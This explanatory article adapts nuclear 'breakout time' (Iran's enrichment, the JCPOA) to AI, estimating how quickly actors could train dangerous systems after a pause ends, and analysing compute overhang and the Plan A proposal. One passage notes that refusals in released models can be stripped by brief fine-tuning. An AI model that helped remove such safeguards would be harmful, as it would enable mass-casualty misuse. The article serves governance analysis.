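# Breakout Time for Dangerous AI: How Quickly a Pause or a Safeguard Could Be Undone

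## Breakout time in nuclear policy

Breakout time is the time a country would need, after deciding to try, to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Diplomats and analysts have used the measure mostly for Iran. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), aimed to keep its breakout time at about a year.

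Writers on AI policy have borrowed the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it is much better documented. One proposal models a pause in AI development on the Iran deal. For AI, breakout time is how long a company, a state or a smaller group would need to turn the chips, models and expertise it already has into a dangerous AI system. It matters when a pause breaks down or when someone strips the safeguards from an existing model.

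### Latency, and how much uranium counts as a bomb

A country can be able to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. Specialists call this nuclear latency, and it comes in degrees. A state with enrichment plants, trained engineers and a stock of uranium is much closer to a bomb than a state with one research reactor. In that sense every country has a breakout time, as the Arms Control Association points out in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), though for most it would be very long.

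Iran is the standard example. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical skill to make a bomb but had not made the political decision to do so, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, confirmed in 2016 that the judgment still stood. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, describes Tehran's policy as keeping "nuclear threshold status" and argues that the war that began in February 2026 showed that the policy was foolish.

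To express latency in months, analysts estimate the time needed to obtain a fixed amount of material. They usually use the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. This is roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Below that level, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms.

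Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapon designers want around 90%. At that enrichment, a significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of uranium metal. This threshold is a convention, and experienced nuclear states make warheads with less. But the Arms Control Association expects that Iran, which has never tested a device, would need at least the full amount because some material is wasted in manufacture.

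### What goes into the estimate

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall. Engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU). Estimates of Iran's breakout time depend mainly on how many centrifuges it has, how many SWU each delivers in a year, how much uranium it holds, and how far it has already enriched that uranium.

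A standard formula gives the work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. The breakout time is the required SWU divided by the plant's yearly output, not counting the time needed to set up the machines.

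The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives the example of a plant that delivers 6,000 SWU a year. Each kilogram of 90% enriched uranium requires 17.70 SWU, so the plant makes about 338 kilograms a year, which contain 305 kilograms of uranium-235. That is twelve significant quantities a year, or one a month.

The separative work per kilogram is this low only when the feed is already enriched above the grade used in power reactors. For natural uranium feed, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, the formula gives about 193 SWU per kilogram, and the same centrifuges would need nearly eleven months to produce enough for a first bomb.

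Both results assume perfect performance, which the Washington Institute calls unlikely. Analysts also have to guess how quickly Iran could re-pipe its centrifuges for higher enrichment, how many would break in the process and how many it could add. They know the first-generation model, the IR-1, fairly well from more than a decade of inspection reports, but there is no such public record for Iran's advanced models. Many estimates therefore describe a worst case, and estimates from competent teams can differ by months.

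The enrichment of the feed matters because nearly all the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach 90% is already gone at 20%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67%, a typical reactor grade, 26 remain. At 20% there are four, at 60% less than one, and at 90% about a ninth of one.

Separative work follows roughly the same pattern as the atom count. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Arms Control Association puts the share at about 90% for uranium enriched to 20%. A country can therefore build up a stock of enriched uranium slowly for a stated civilian purpose, then enrich it to weapons grade quickly.

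### How the 2015 deal bought a year

By 2013 Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges in operation and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Nobody disputed that its breakout time was too short, but estimates varied. The Arms Control Association puts it at two to three months. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, said "about two months", a figure that FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) criticizes. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) gives a shorter time, "on the order of weeks".

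American negotiators had instructions to push the interval to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, Defense One reports. An interim agreement came first, under which Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted what it had. The JCPOA then set limits on each input:

- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of them IR-1s, for ten years
- a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, for 15 years
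- enrichment to no more than 3.67%, also for 15 years

The one-year breakout time depends on the limits on both the uranium stockpile and centrifuges, so negotiators could have allowed a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges and kept the same interval. With the stockpile fixed at 300 kilograms, breakout time is inversely proportional to enrichment capacity. The Bipartisan Policy Center, in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, calculated that a breakout in four weeks would take about 13 times the permitted capacity. During the talks, another analysis from the Washington Institute found that cutting Iran's low-enriched gas from nearly eight tons to 500 kilograms could still leave a breakout time of only seven to eight months, given the enrichment capacity it assumed.

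The same Washington Institute analysis treats breakout time as the sum of two intervals, the time to detect a violation and the time to bring Iran back into compliance. Both are hard to estimate because they depend on governments and committees as much as on instruments. The twelve-month figure was a political judgment about how slowly those governments and committees might act, and critics of the deal complained that it was "only" twelve.

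It was also temporary. In *Iran's Long-Term Enrichment Plan* (2016), the Institute for Science and International Security used the schedule of new centrifuges that Iran had negotiated as part of the deal to estimate a breakout time of four months in year 13 of the deal. In 2015, before it had seen the schedule, the Institute had estimated six months.

The IAEA decides how often to inspect using detection targets it calls timeliness goals. An edition of its safeguards glossary on file with the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the standard intervals. Inspectors should be able to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for material that could go straight into a weapon, such as fresh highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months if the material has been through a reactor and is highly radioactive, and a year for material that first needs further enrichment or similar processing.

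The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency matches these goals to the time a state would need to convert diverted material into bomb parts. The agency makes the deliberately harsh assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors who arrive after the conversion would be too late to do more than report it.

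### After the deal

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018, and Iran gradually began to exceed the deal's limits from May 2019. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.8 months for late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. By June 2020 Iran held 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months.

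Talks to restore the deal failed in 2022. By late 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, Iran could have produced the material for one weapon in two weeks or less. The main reason was its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which had already been through almost all of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium at those plants (reported in Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

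The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) wrote in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that the total was nearly 50 times the JCPOA limit and that the highly enriched part amounted to more than ten significant quantities.

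A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA told its board that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them. Its analysts, looking at satellite images earlier in 2026, had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

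The IAEA's own standard is that inspectors should check such material about once a month. After five months without access, the agency called verification "long overdue", according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. By November 2026 the gap had grown to seventeen months. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of all the bombed sites, and that the agency did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack.

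Negotiations have not settled what will happen to Iran's enriched uranium. A US-Iranian memorandum in June 2026 called on Iran to at least dilute it, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iranian officials refuse to send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

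The press still publishes estimates of Iran's breakout time. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the uranium at Isfahan could yield material for nine or ten weapons "within weeks", after further enrichment. That estimate depends on whether Iran can still enrich the uranium. A short interval is plausible if Iran has a few hundred working centrifuges somewhere and can reach its cylinders, but if it has no centrifuges, the interval includes the time needed to build a plant. Outsiders know the formula as well as they did in 2015, but they no longer have trustworthy numbers to put into it.

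### Secret plants, and the step from material to weapon

The usual calculation assumes an open breakout, in which Iran would use all its known machines and material, in plants that inspectors visit, and accept that the world would soon notice. Iran could instead attempt a "sneak-out" through undeclared facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* records that American intelligence agencies have judged this more likely if Iran ever decided to build a bomb. Defense One notes that a sneak-out that relied only on secret sites would take much longer. It might still succeed, because other governments cannot respond until somebody finds it.

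A state could also combine the two routes by moving uranium it enriched in a declared plant to a small secret one. This would give it most of the speed of a breakout and most of the secrecy of a sneak-out, and since 2025 it has looked like the more serious worry. Ynet reports that Iran keeps most of its uranium enriched to 60% in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving hundreds of kilograms would not require large transport equipment.

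To turn enriched uranium into a weapon, engineers would still have to convert the gas to metal, shape the core, assemble it with the explosives and electronics, and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who thought this would take about a year. It also cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that estimated six months for the material and about two years for the weapon. The Iran Primer gives several months to more than a year for a deliverable warhead, as of late 2024. Estimates for 2026 are scarce. Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) reports experts' warnings that Iran could have a bomb in under a year.

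Policy settled on the production of fissile material, even though the later steps take so long, because it is the last stage that outsiders can expect to see clearly. Enrichment needs large plants and produces material that inspectors can weigh. Weapon assembly can go on in an ordinary building, so outsiders would find it hard to follow, although they could still act at that point. The Arms Control Association objects that a narrow focus on fissile material makes the danger look more immediate than it is and can serve as an argument for bombing.

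It adds that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time shrank by more than half between 2019 and 2020, yet Iranian officials announced each step to the IAEA in advance, and the US State Department saw no decision to build a weapon. One bomb of an untested design would also be a weak deterrent for Iran. Building several would take more material and time, and would carry a greater risk of discovery.

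### Terms for the AI case

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by using software to adjust its weights repeatedly against a huge body of data until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Large training runs take so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

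Specialised chips do this arithmetic. There are many types, so analysts often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. As with centrifuges, the time needed is the work required divided by the rate at which the equipment does it. If chips average 40% of their top speed, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 290 days on 10,000 H100e and about 29 days on 100,000.

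Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can add a skill or change the model's behaviour, including how readily it refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

Improvements in methods and data, known as algorithmic progress, reduce the compute needed to reach a given AI capability from year to year. Uranium enrichment has no real counterpart. A better centrifuge is like a faster chip because it does the same work sooner, but the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium stays the same for given concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed and waste.

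A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to making the strongest AI systems more capable. By itself, it leaves in place everything that already exists, including the chips, the weights and the people who know how to use them.

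## What breakout time means for an AI system

An estimate of breakout time for a dangerous AI system must specify four things: the actor, the resources it starts with, the dangerous capability that marks the endpoint, and the moment from which time is measured. Nuclear analysts seldom have to specify these, because they are nearly always asking how fast Iran could produce enough uranium for one bomb.

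Writers on AI have no standard definition of breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, uses the term in two ways. One passage defines it as the time an actor would need to carry out any prohibited AI activity, such as secretly making an H100-class chip or building a covert data centre. Another defines it as the time needed to succeed at dangerous AI development "once efforts start in earnest". A country might need years to make its own chips but only weeks to train a model on chips it has already bought, so estimates under the two definitions can differ widely without contradicting each other. It is clearer to treat chip-making and construction as preparation, and to measure breakout time up to the point when the dangerous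 system exists.

### The four choices

The actor matters because several actors can have access to the same chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The tenant can use these rented chips, but so can the owner if it evicts the tenant, or a government if it seizes the data centre.

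Starting resources include everything the actor could switch to a dangerous project: chips, weights, methods and staff. Methods are easy to overlook. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause agreed between the United States and China, companies would publish new algorithms and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that broke the deal could apply the banned methods almost at once.

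Barnett and Scher leave open whether a halt should guard only against extinction or also against harms that would kill billions or millions of people. Breakout time is generally shorter when the endpoint is set at a less severe harm.

Breakout time can be measured from the decision to try, from the first diversion of chips or from the first open breach of an agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before a deal takes effect. Measuring from the breach instead of the decision leaves out those twelve months, which makes the breakout time look alarmingly short even though the chips are no faster.

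### The basic formula

The simplest estimate has two parts:

breakout time = preparation time + (remaining training compute ÷ usable compute per day)

Usable compute per day is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the actor achieves in practice (utilisation), times the 86,400 seconds in a day. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the same multiplication to estimate the compute past models took. It gives 30–50% as the usual utilisation for large training runs. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

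Suppose an actor has 100,000 H100e in a finished data centre, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the site delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would then take about 290 days, or about 29 days with ten times the chips. Neither figure accounts for improvements in methods that would reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

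| Usable chips (H100e) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The figure of 10^27 FLOP is only an illustration, at about the scale of the strongest current models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this uncertainty about the limits in their draft treaty and choose low ones because of it.

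The chip numbers are more realistic. The largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. The biggest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate and could finish the 10^27 run in about 20 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), would need almost a year.

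Errors in the hardware assumptions change these results moderately. At 30% utilisation the 290 days become 386, and at 50% they become 231. Training in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, would cut the time to about 145 days at the original utilisation. Errors about the endpoint can be much larger. Even for existing models, Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in its most confident compute estimates and an error of about 31-fold in its most speculative ones. For a system that nobody has built, the uncertainty could easily cover the table's whole range.

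Preparation can take longer than training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a lagging state that has just acquired the chips for a training run at a treaty's limit of 10^27 FLOP and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is twelve months. A gigawatt supplies roughly a million H100-equivalent chips, so the training run would add only another month. The state would therefore need about five months in total at the faster pace and thirteen at the slower. Buying more chips would barely shorten either total, whereas an actor with a finished site of 100,000 chips would spend almost all of its breakout time on training.

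The formula also assumes that the actor gets the run right the first time. Experiments, failed runs and testing after the run also use chips. An actor can skip most of this only if it is repeating a run it has already done.

### Three endpoints

#### Help with a mass-casualty weapon

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI that can do the work of a skilled virologist would lower the barrier for "rogue actors". They treat this as a separate danger from superintelligence, and it can arrive with much less computing power. If an existing model already has the knowledge and is limited only by its safeguards, the only training compute still needed is what it takes to remove them. Barnett and Scher conclude that if fine-tuning is enough to make a model dangerous, governments must worry about even small amounts of compute.

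The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, and it would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. Sixteen H100e at 40% utilisation deliver about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and finish a fine-tuning job of 10^21 FLOP in less than two. A handful of people could do this. Breakout time ends when the model gives useful help. Making the weapon would take further time, just as Iran would still have to build a bomb around its uranium.

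#### Automated AI research

Automation of AI research could mean at least two things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a capability scale that puts the Automated Coder, a model that automates machine learning engineering, at 0 and "top-expert-dominating AI", which surpasses human scientists in every domain, at 1. Gan assumes, following an AI Futures Project scenario, that a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. If that is roughly right, estimates of the same developer's breakout time will differ by about a year and a half depending on which milestone they use as the endpoint.

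Reaching either milestone probably takes a frontier training run, so the actor has to be a large company or a state, and the formula applies fairly well. The actor also needs chips after training, because one copy of an automated researcher adds only one researcher, and the danger comes from running very many copies. An actor that has finished the run already has chips for this, since the ones that trained the model can then run the copies.

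#### Superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". No one has built such a system, so there is no past training run to use as a guide. In most scenarios, superintelligence comes from automated research, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. Scher and colleagues expect that this loop, called an intelligence explosion, could take anywhere from months to a few years. In these scenarios, the breakout time is the time needed to automate research plus the length of the intelligence explosion.

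The basic formula cannot supply the length of the explosion, because the explosion is a long series of experiments and training runs whose total size nobody can state beforehand. Gan uses an equation for the rate of progress instead:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

F is capability, K is total compute and x is the share of compute that goes to research. The function φ is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and ε is how much extra compute helps. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability.

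Ten times the chips would then speed up research about 3.2 times. The AI Futures Project estimates about five times, according to Forethought. The basic formula gives the full ten. Applying it to superintelligence therefore exaggerates both how much a large stock of chips helps whoever has them and how much time a government gains by taking chips away.

### Hard cases

An actor may have chips but no weights. This is common, since the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Under the definition, each of the other owners would have to do the whole training run. A cloud company with a million H100e needs 29 days for 10^27 FLOP on paper. In practice it also needs a team that knows how to run the training, and the months spent hiring one count as preparation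 time. No good public estimate of that delay exists, so preparation time is the least certain number in the formula for this kind of actor.

The reverse case is an actor with weights and almost no chips, such as a thief with a copy of a frontier model. If the model is still 10^26 FLOP short of the endpoint, a hundred H100e would take 79 years to close the gap, so the realistic breakout time is the time it takes to buy, rent or seize more chips. If the stolen model is already at the endpoint, the thief only has to run it. H100-equivalents are a poor measure for that, because they count only arithmetic, while running a large model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares hardware on all three. Whether a few chips are enough depends again on the endpoint, since a single copy might be enough to help with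 a weapon, but an intelligence explosion would need many copies.

Breakout time is harder to apply to a released model held back only by its refusals. The model meets the definition, since the weights are the starting resource, harmful help is the endpoint, and the interval is the few hours or days needed to strip out the refusals. But everyone who downloads the model has roughly the same short breakout time, starting on the day of release, and no government can recall the copies. Estimating the interval is most useful before release, while the developer can still lengthen it. One way to do so is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this approach on models that take about five days to train on 128 H100s.

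Breakout time is hardest to measure when nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system. Analysts can then only time a substitute, such as how long a run takes to cross a legal limit. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100e passes in about seven hours. Yet the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its release did not lead to catastrophe. A report that gives only the time needed to break the limit, and not the time needed to build a dangerous system, can therefore cause needless panic.

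Analysts can still give a range of endpoints, with a probability for each. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough for a dangerous system, and a 50% chance that 10^27 is. For the site with 100,000 H100e, that means a 10% risk after 29 days and a 50% risk after 290. These probabilities are guesses, but readers can substitute their own. A government that cannot tolerate a 10% risk would have to plan for a breakout time of 29 days.

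### Where the comparison with uranium fails

AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium. That figure is a convention, but it is based on the physics of a chain reaction and on bombs that governments have built and exploded. A limit on training compute has no comparable basis. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* adds that nobody wants a bomb big enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, whereas the demand for more intelligent AI has no such ceiling. That is a reason to expect people to keep pushing past any threshold, though measuring breakout time only requires choosing one.

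Without knowing how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system, nobody can give a single breakout time such as "one year", at least for superintelligence, but it is still possible to compare limits on chips. An actor with ten times as many usable chips finishes a training run of any given size in a tenth of the time. A negotiator can therefore know that one proposed limit would make a dangerous training run take twice as long as another would, without knowing how many months the run would take under either.

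AI progress also accelerates because a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Uranium enrichment gets quicker towards the end too, but the work required can be calculated exactly, and enriched uranium does not make a centrifuge spin faster. In Gan's model, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. The developer needs about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and only three for the rest.

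Growing compute accounts for part of that acceleration. With compute frozen at its starting level, Gan's equation gives about 24 months for the first half of the scale and a little under eight for the second. If inspectors judged a project to be halfway along when it was three-quarters of the way, they would expect to have nearly eight months left but would have less than three. This kind of feedback widens the error, especially near the endpoint, when the estimate matters most. The concept still works, but an analyst has to replace the constant daily rate in the basic formula with a model of how research speeds up, and nobody has yet tested such a model on a real case.

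Chips have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium does. Hardware that could train a dangerous system can also serve customers, so owning it proves little about intent. The amount of "usable compute" also depends on how much ordinary business the actor would give up. A company with a million H100e needs 290 days for the 10^27 run if it quietly diverts a tenth of them, or 29 days if it turns away all its customers, which they will notice. This only widens the error in the estimate, and an analyst can handle it by giving both figures. Negotiators face a larger difficulty, because a cap on chips low enough to give a long breakout time would also shut down services that people use.

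Finally, people can copy weights and methods because they are information. If Iran moves a cylinder of uranium, inspectors can find it missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The training compute the thief still needs may then fall from 10^27 FLOP to zero overnight. Forethought describes how a country caught breaking Plan A might copy out its new weights and algorithms just before its rivals destroyed its data centres, giving it a head start in the next race.

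For endpoints that need a lot of computing power, copying makes a breakout estimate less certain but still useful, because whoever holds the copy still has to find the chips. Anyone who gives a figure for such an actor should state whether it assumes no theft. The comparison with uranium fails for a public model that becomes dangerous once someone removes its refusals. The negotiators of the 2015 deal could lengthen Iran's breakout time by shipping uranium out of the country, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

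## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

If chip factories keep running during a pause, breakout time gets shorter every year the pause lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If the owner of a site with 100,000 H100e added chips at that pace, the time needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP would fall from 290 days at the start of the pause to 97 days after one year and 32 days after two, even with no improvement in methods.

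Researchers use the term "compute overhang" for accumulated computing power that is not being used for AI development but that its owners could quickly switch to it. Even supporters of a pause take this danger seriously. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that excess compute could cause very fast progress once an international agreement ends.

### The overhang argument

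The argument has four premises: manufacturers keep making chips during the pause, the pause restricts only how people use them, owners can redirect them quickly, and more chips make the later advance faster.

Chip production might slow without any rule against it. A commenter on Forethought's essay about Plan A points out that the money for the current build-up comes from language models, and investors who no longer expected better models would presumably order fewer chips. How far orders fell would depend on the kind of pause. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's domestic proposal would make companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers. Companies would keep their revenue, which makes this pause affordable but also gives them a reason to buy more chips, so the overhang could grow.

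Governments could directly limit the production of advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design these chips, and only a few manufacturers, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. Chips not made during a pause would not be available when it ended. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. A production limit would therefore prevent most of the overhang, but the chips that already exist would remain.

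Stricter rules on use would not have the same effect. If the United States and China had to pause at short notice, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. The owners would still have the chips and could turn them back on. Companies could also generate training data during a pause and save it for later, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

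How quickly computing power could be redirected depends partly on the hardware. Plan A would refit data centres so that their chips could run finished models but not train new ones. A violator would have to undo the refit first, probably while inspectors were watching. The refit helps less against an intelligence explosion than against a single training run, because an explosion also needs chips to run automated researchers, which refitted chips could still do.

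Hardly anyone disputes that chips accumulated during a pause would speed up AI progress afterward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes this effect in its model, in which a laboratory that pauses while its stock of chips grows reaches each later level of capability with more computing power. People disagree about how much faster progress would be and whether the added speed would make it more dangerous.

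### Plan A and its "dry tinder"

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), is the clearest test of the argument because it calls for the stock of chips to grow. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. From about 2030 they hold back new algorithms and let capability rise mainly through more computing power, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, for as long as it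 takes.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique in July 2026, compares letting computing power accumulate during a pause to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. He uses the project's own projections, in which computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then roughly 25% to 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude). Davidson calculates that the stock is about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and grows about 100-fold again by 2040.

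He then applies the project's estimate of a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute:

- by 2033, 100 times the compute gives a speed-up of 5² = 25, so an explosion that would have taken a year takes about 15 days
- by 2040, 10,000 times the compute gives 5⁴ = 625, and the year shrinks to about 14 hours

The later figure depends heavily on growth after 2033, for which Davidson uses the middle of the range. At the bottom of the range the explosion would take about a day and a half, and at the top about five hours. The figure also depends on growth before 2033. If the world's stock only tripled each year, as it did in 2025, it would be 27 times larger after three years, and the explosion would take about five weeks. The scenario assumes faster growth partly because AI systems and robots are by then expanding the whole economy extraordinarily fast.

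Davidson also worries that over the 2030s, more companies and countries will acquire enough chips and software to start an explosion, because Plan A deliberately spreads AI among them. Any of them might reach superintelligence in secret within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to move first. If the deal collapsed openly, everyone would be racing with far more computing power than they would have had without the deal.

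How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI development is without a deal. Davidson reasons that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster cannot add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would supply the missing chips and could raise the risk dramatically.

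### The fivefold assumption

The fivefold figure is a forecast that nobody has tested by running intelligence explosions with different amounts of compute. It means that research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, and that this exponent holds across a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Small changes in the exponent change the speed-up a lot. The 0.5 in Gan's equation, which gives a 3.2-fold speed-up, is also an assumption. The table shows how long an explosion that would otherwise take one year would last under these exponents and two more extreme ones.

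| Speed-up from ten times the compute | With 100 times the compute (2033) | With 10,000 times the compute (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3.2 times | 37 days | 4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times | 4 days | 53 minutes |

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, gave a milder estimate than Davidson's in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He suggested that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only about a month away in 2033. He was speaking loosely, but a twelvefold speed-up from 100 times the compute implies an exponent closer to Gan's than to the one Davidson used.

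Some research also involves waiting that more chips cannot shorten. A commenter on Forethought's essay gives the example of an experiment whose result arrives a week after the attempt. More chips allow more attempts at once, but nobody can learn from the first round until the week is over. If a tenth of the year's work consists of such waiting, the explosion would take at least 36 days. It would take about 50 days with a 25-fold speed-up of everything else, and about 37 with a 625-fold speed-up.

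Researchers could find ways around some of these delays, and larger clusters shorten many training runs. But to compress a year into a day, they would have to remove nearly all the delays at once, so the figure for 2040 is much less believable than the one for 2033. Davidson's objection doesn't depend on the 2040 figure, because even the slower estimates for 2033 leave governments one to three months, far less than the year the Iran deal aimed for.

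A short pause would do less damage. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped alone, China would need about a year to catch up, which limits how long such a pause could last. If the stock of compute tripled in that time, a one-year explosion would shrink to between five and six months under the fivefold assumption. The project therefore considers protecting against an overhang less important for a domestic pause than for an international one, which could last decades.

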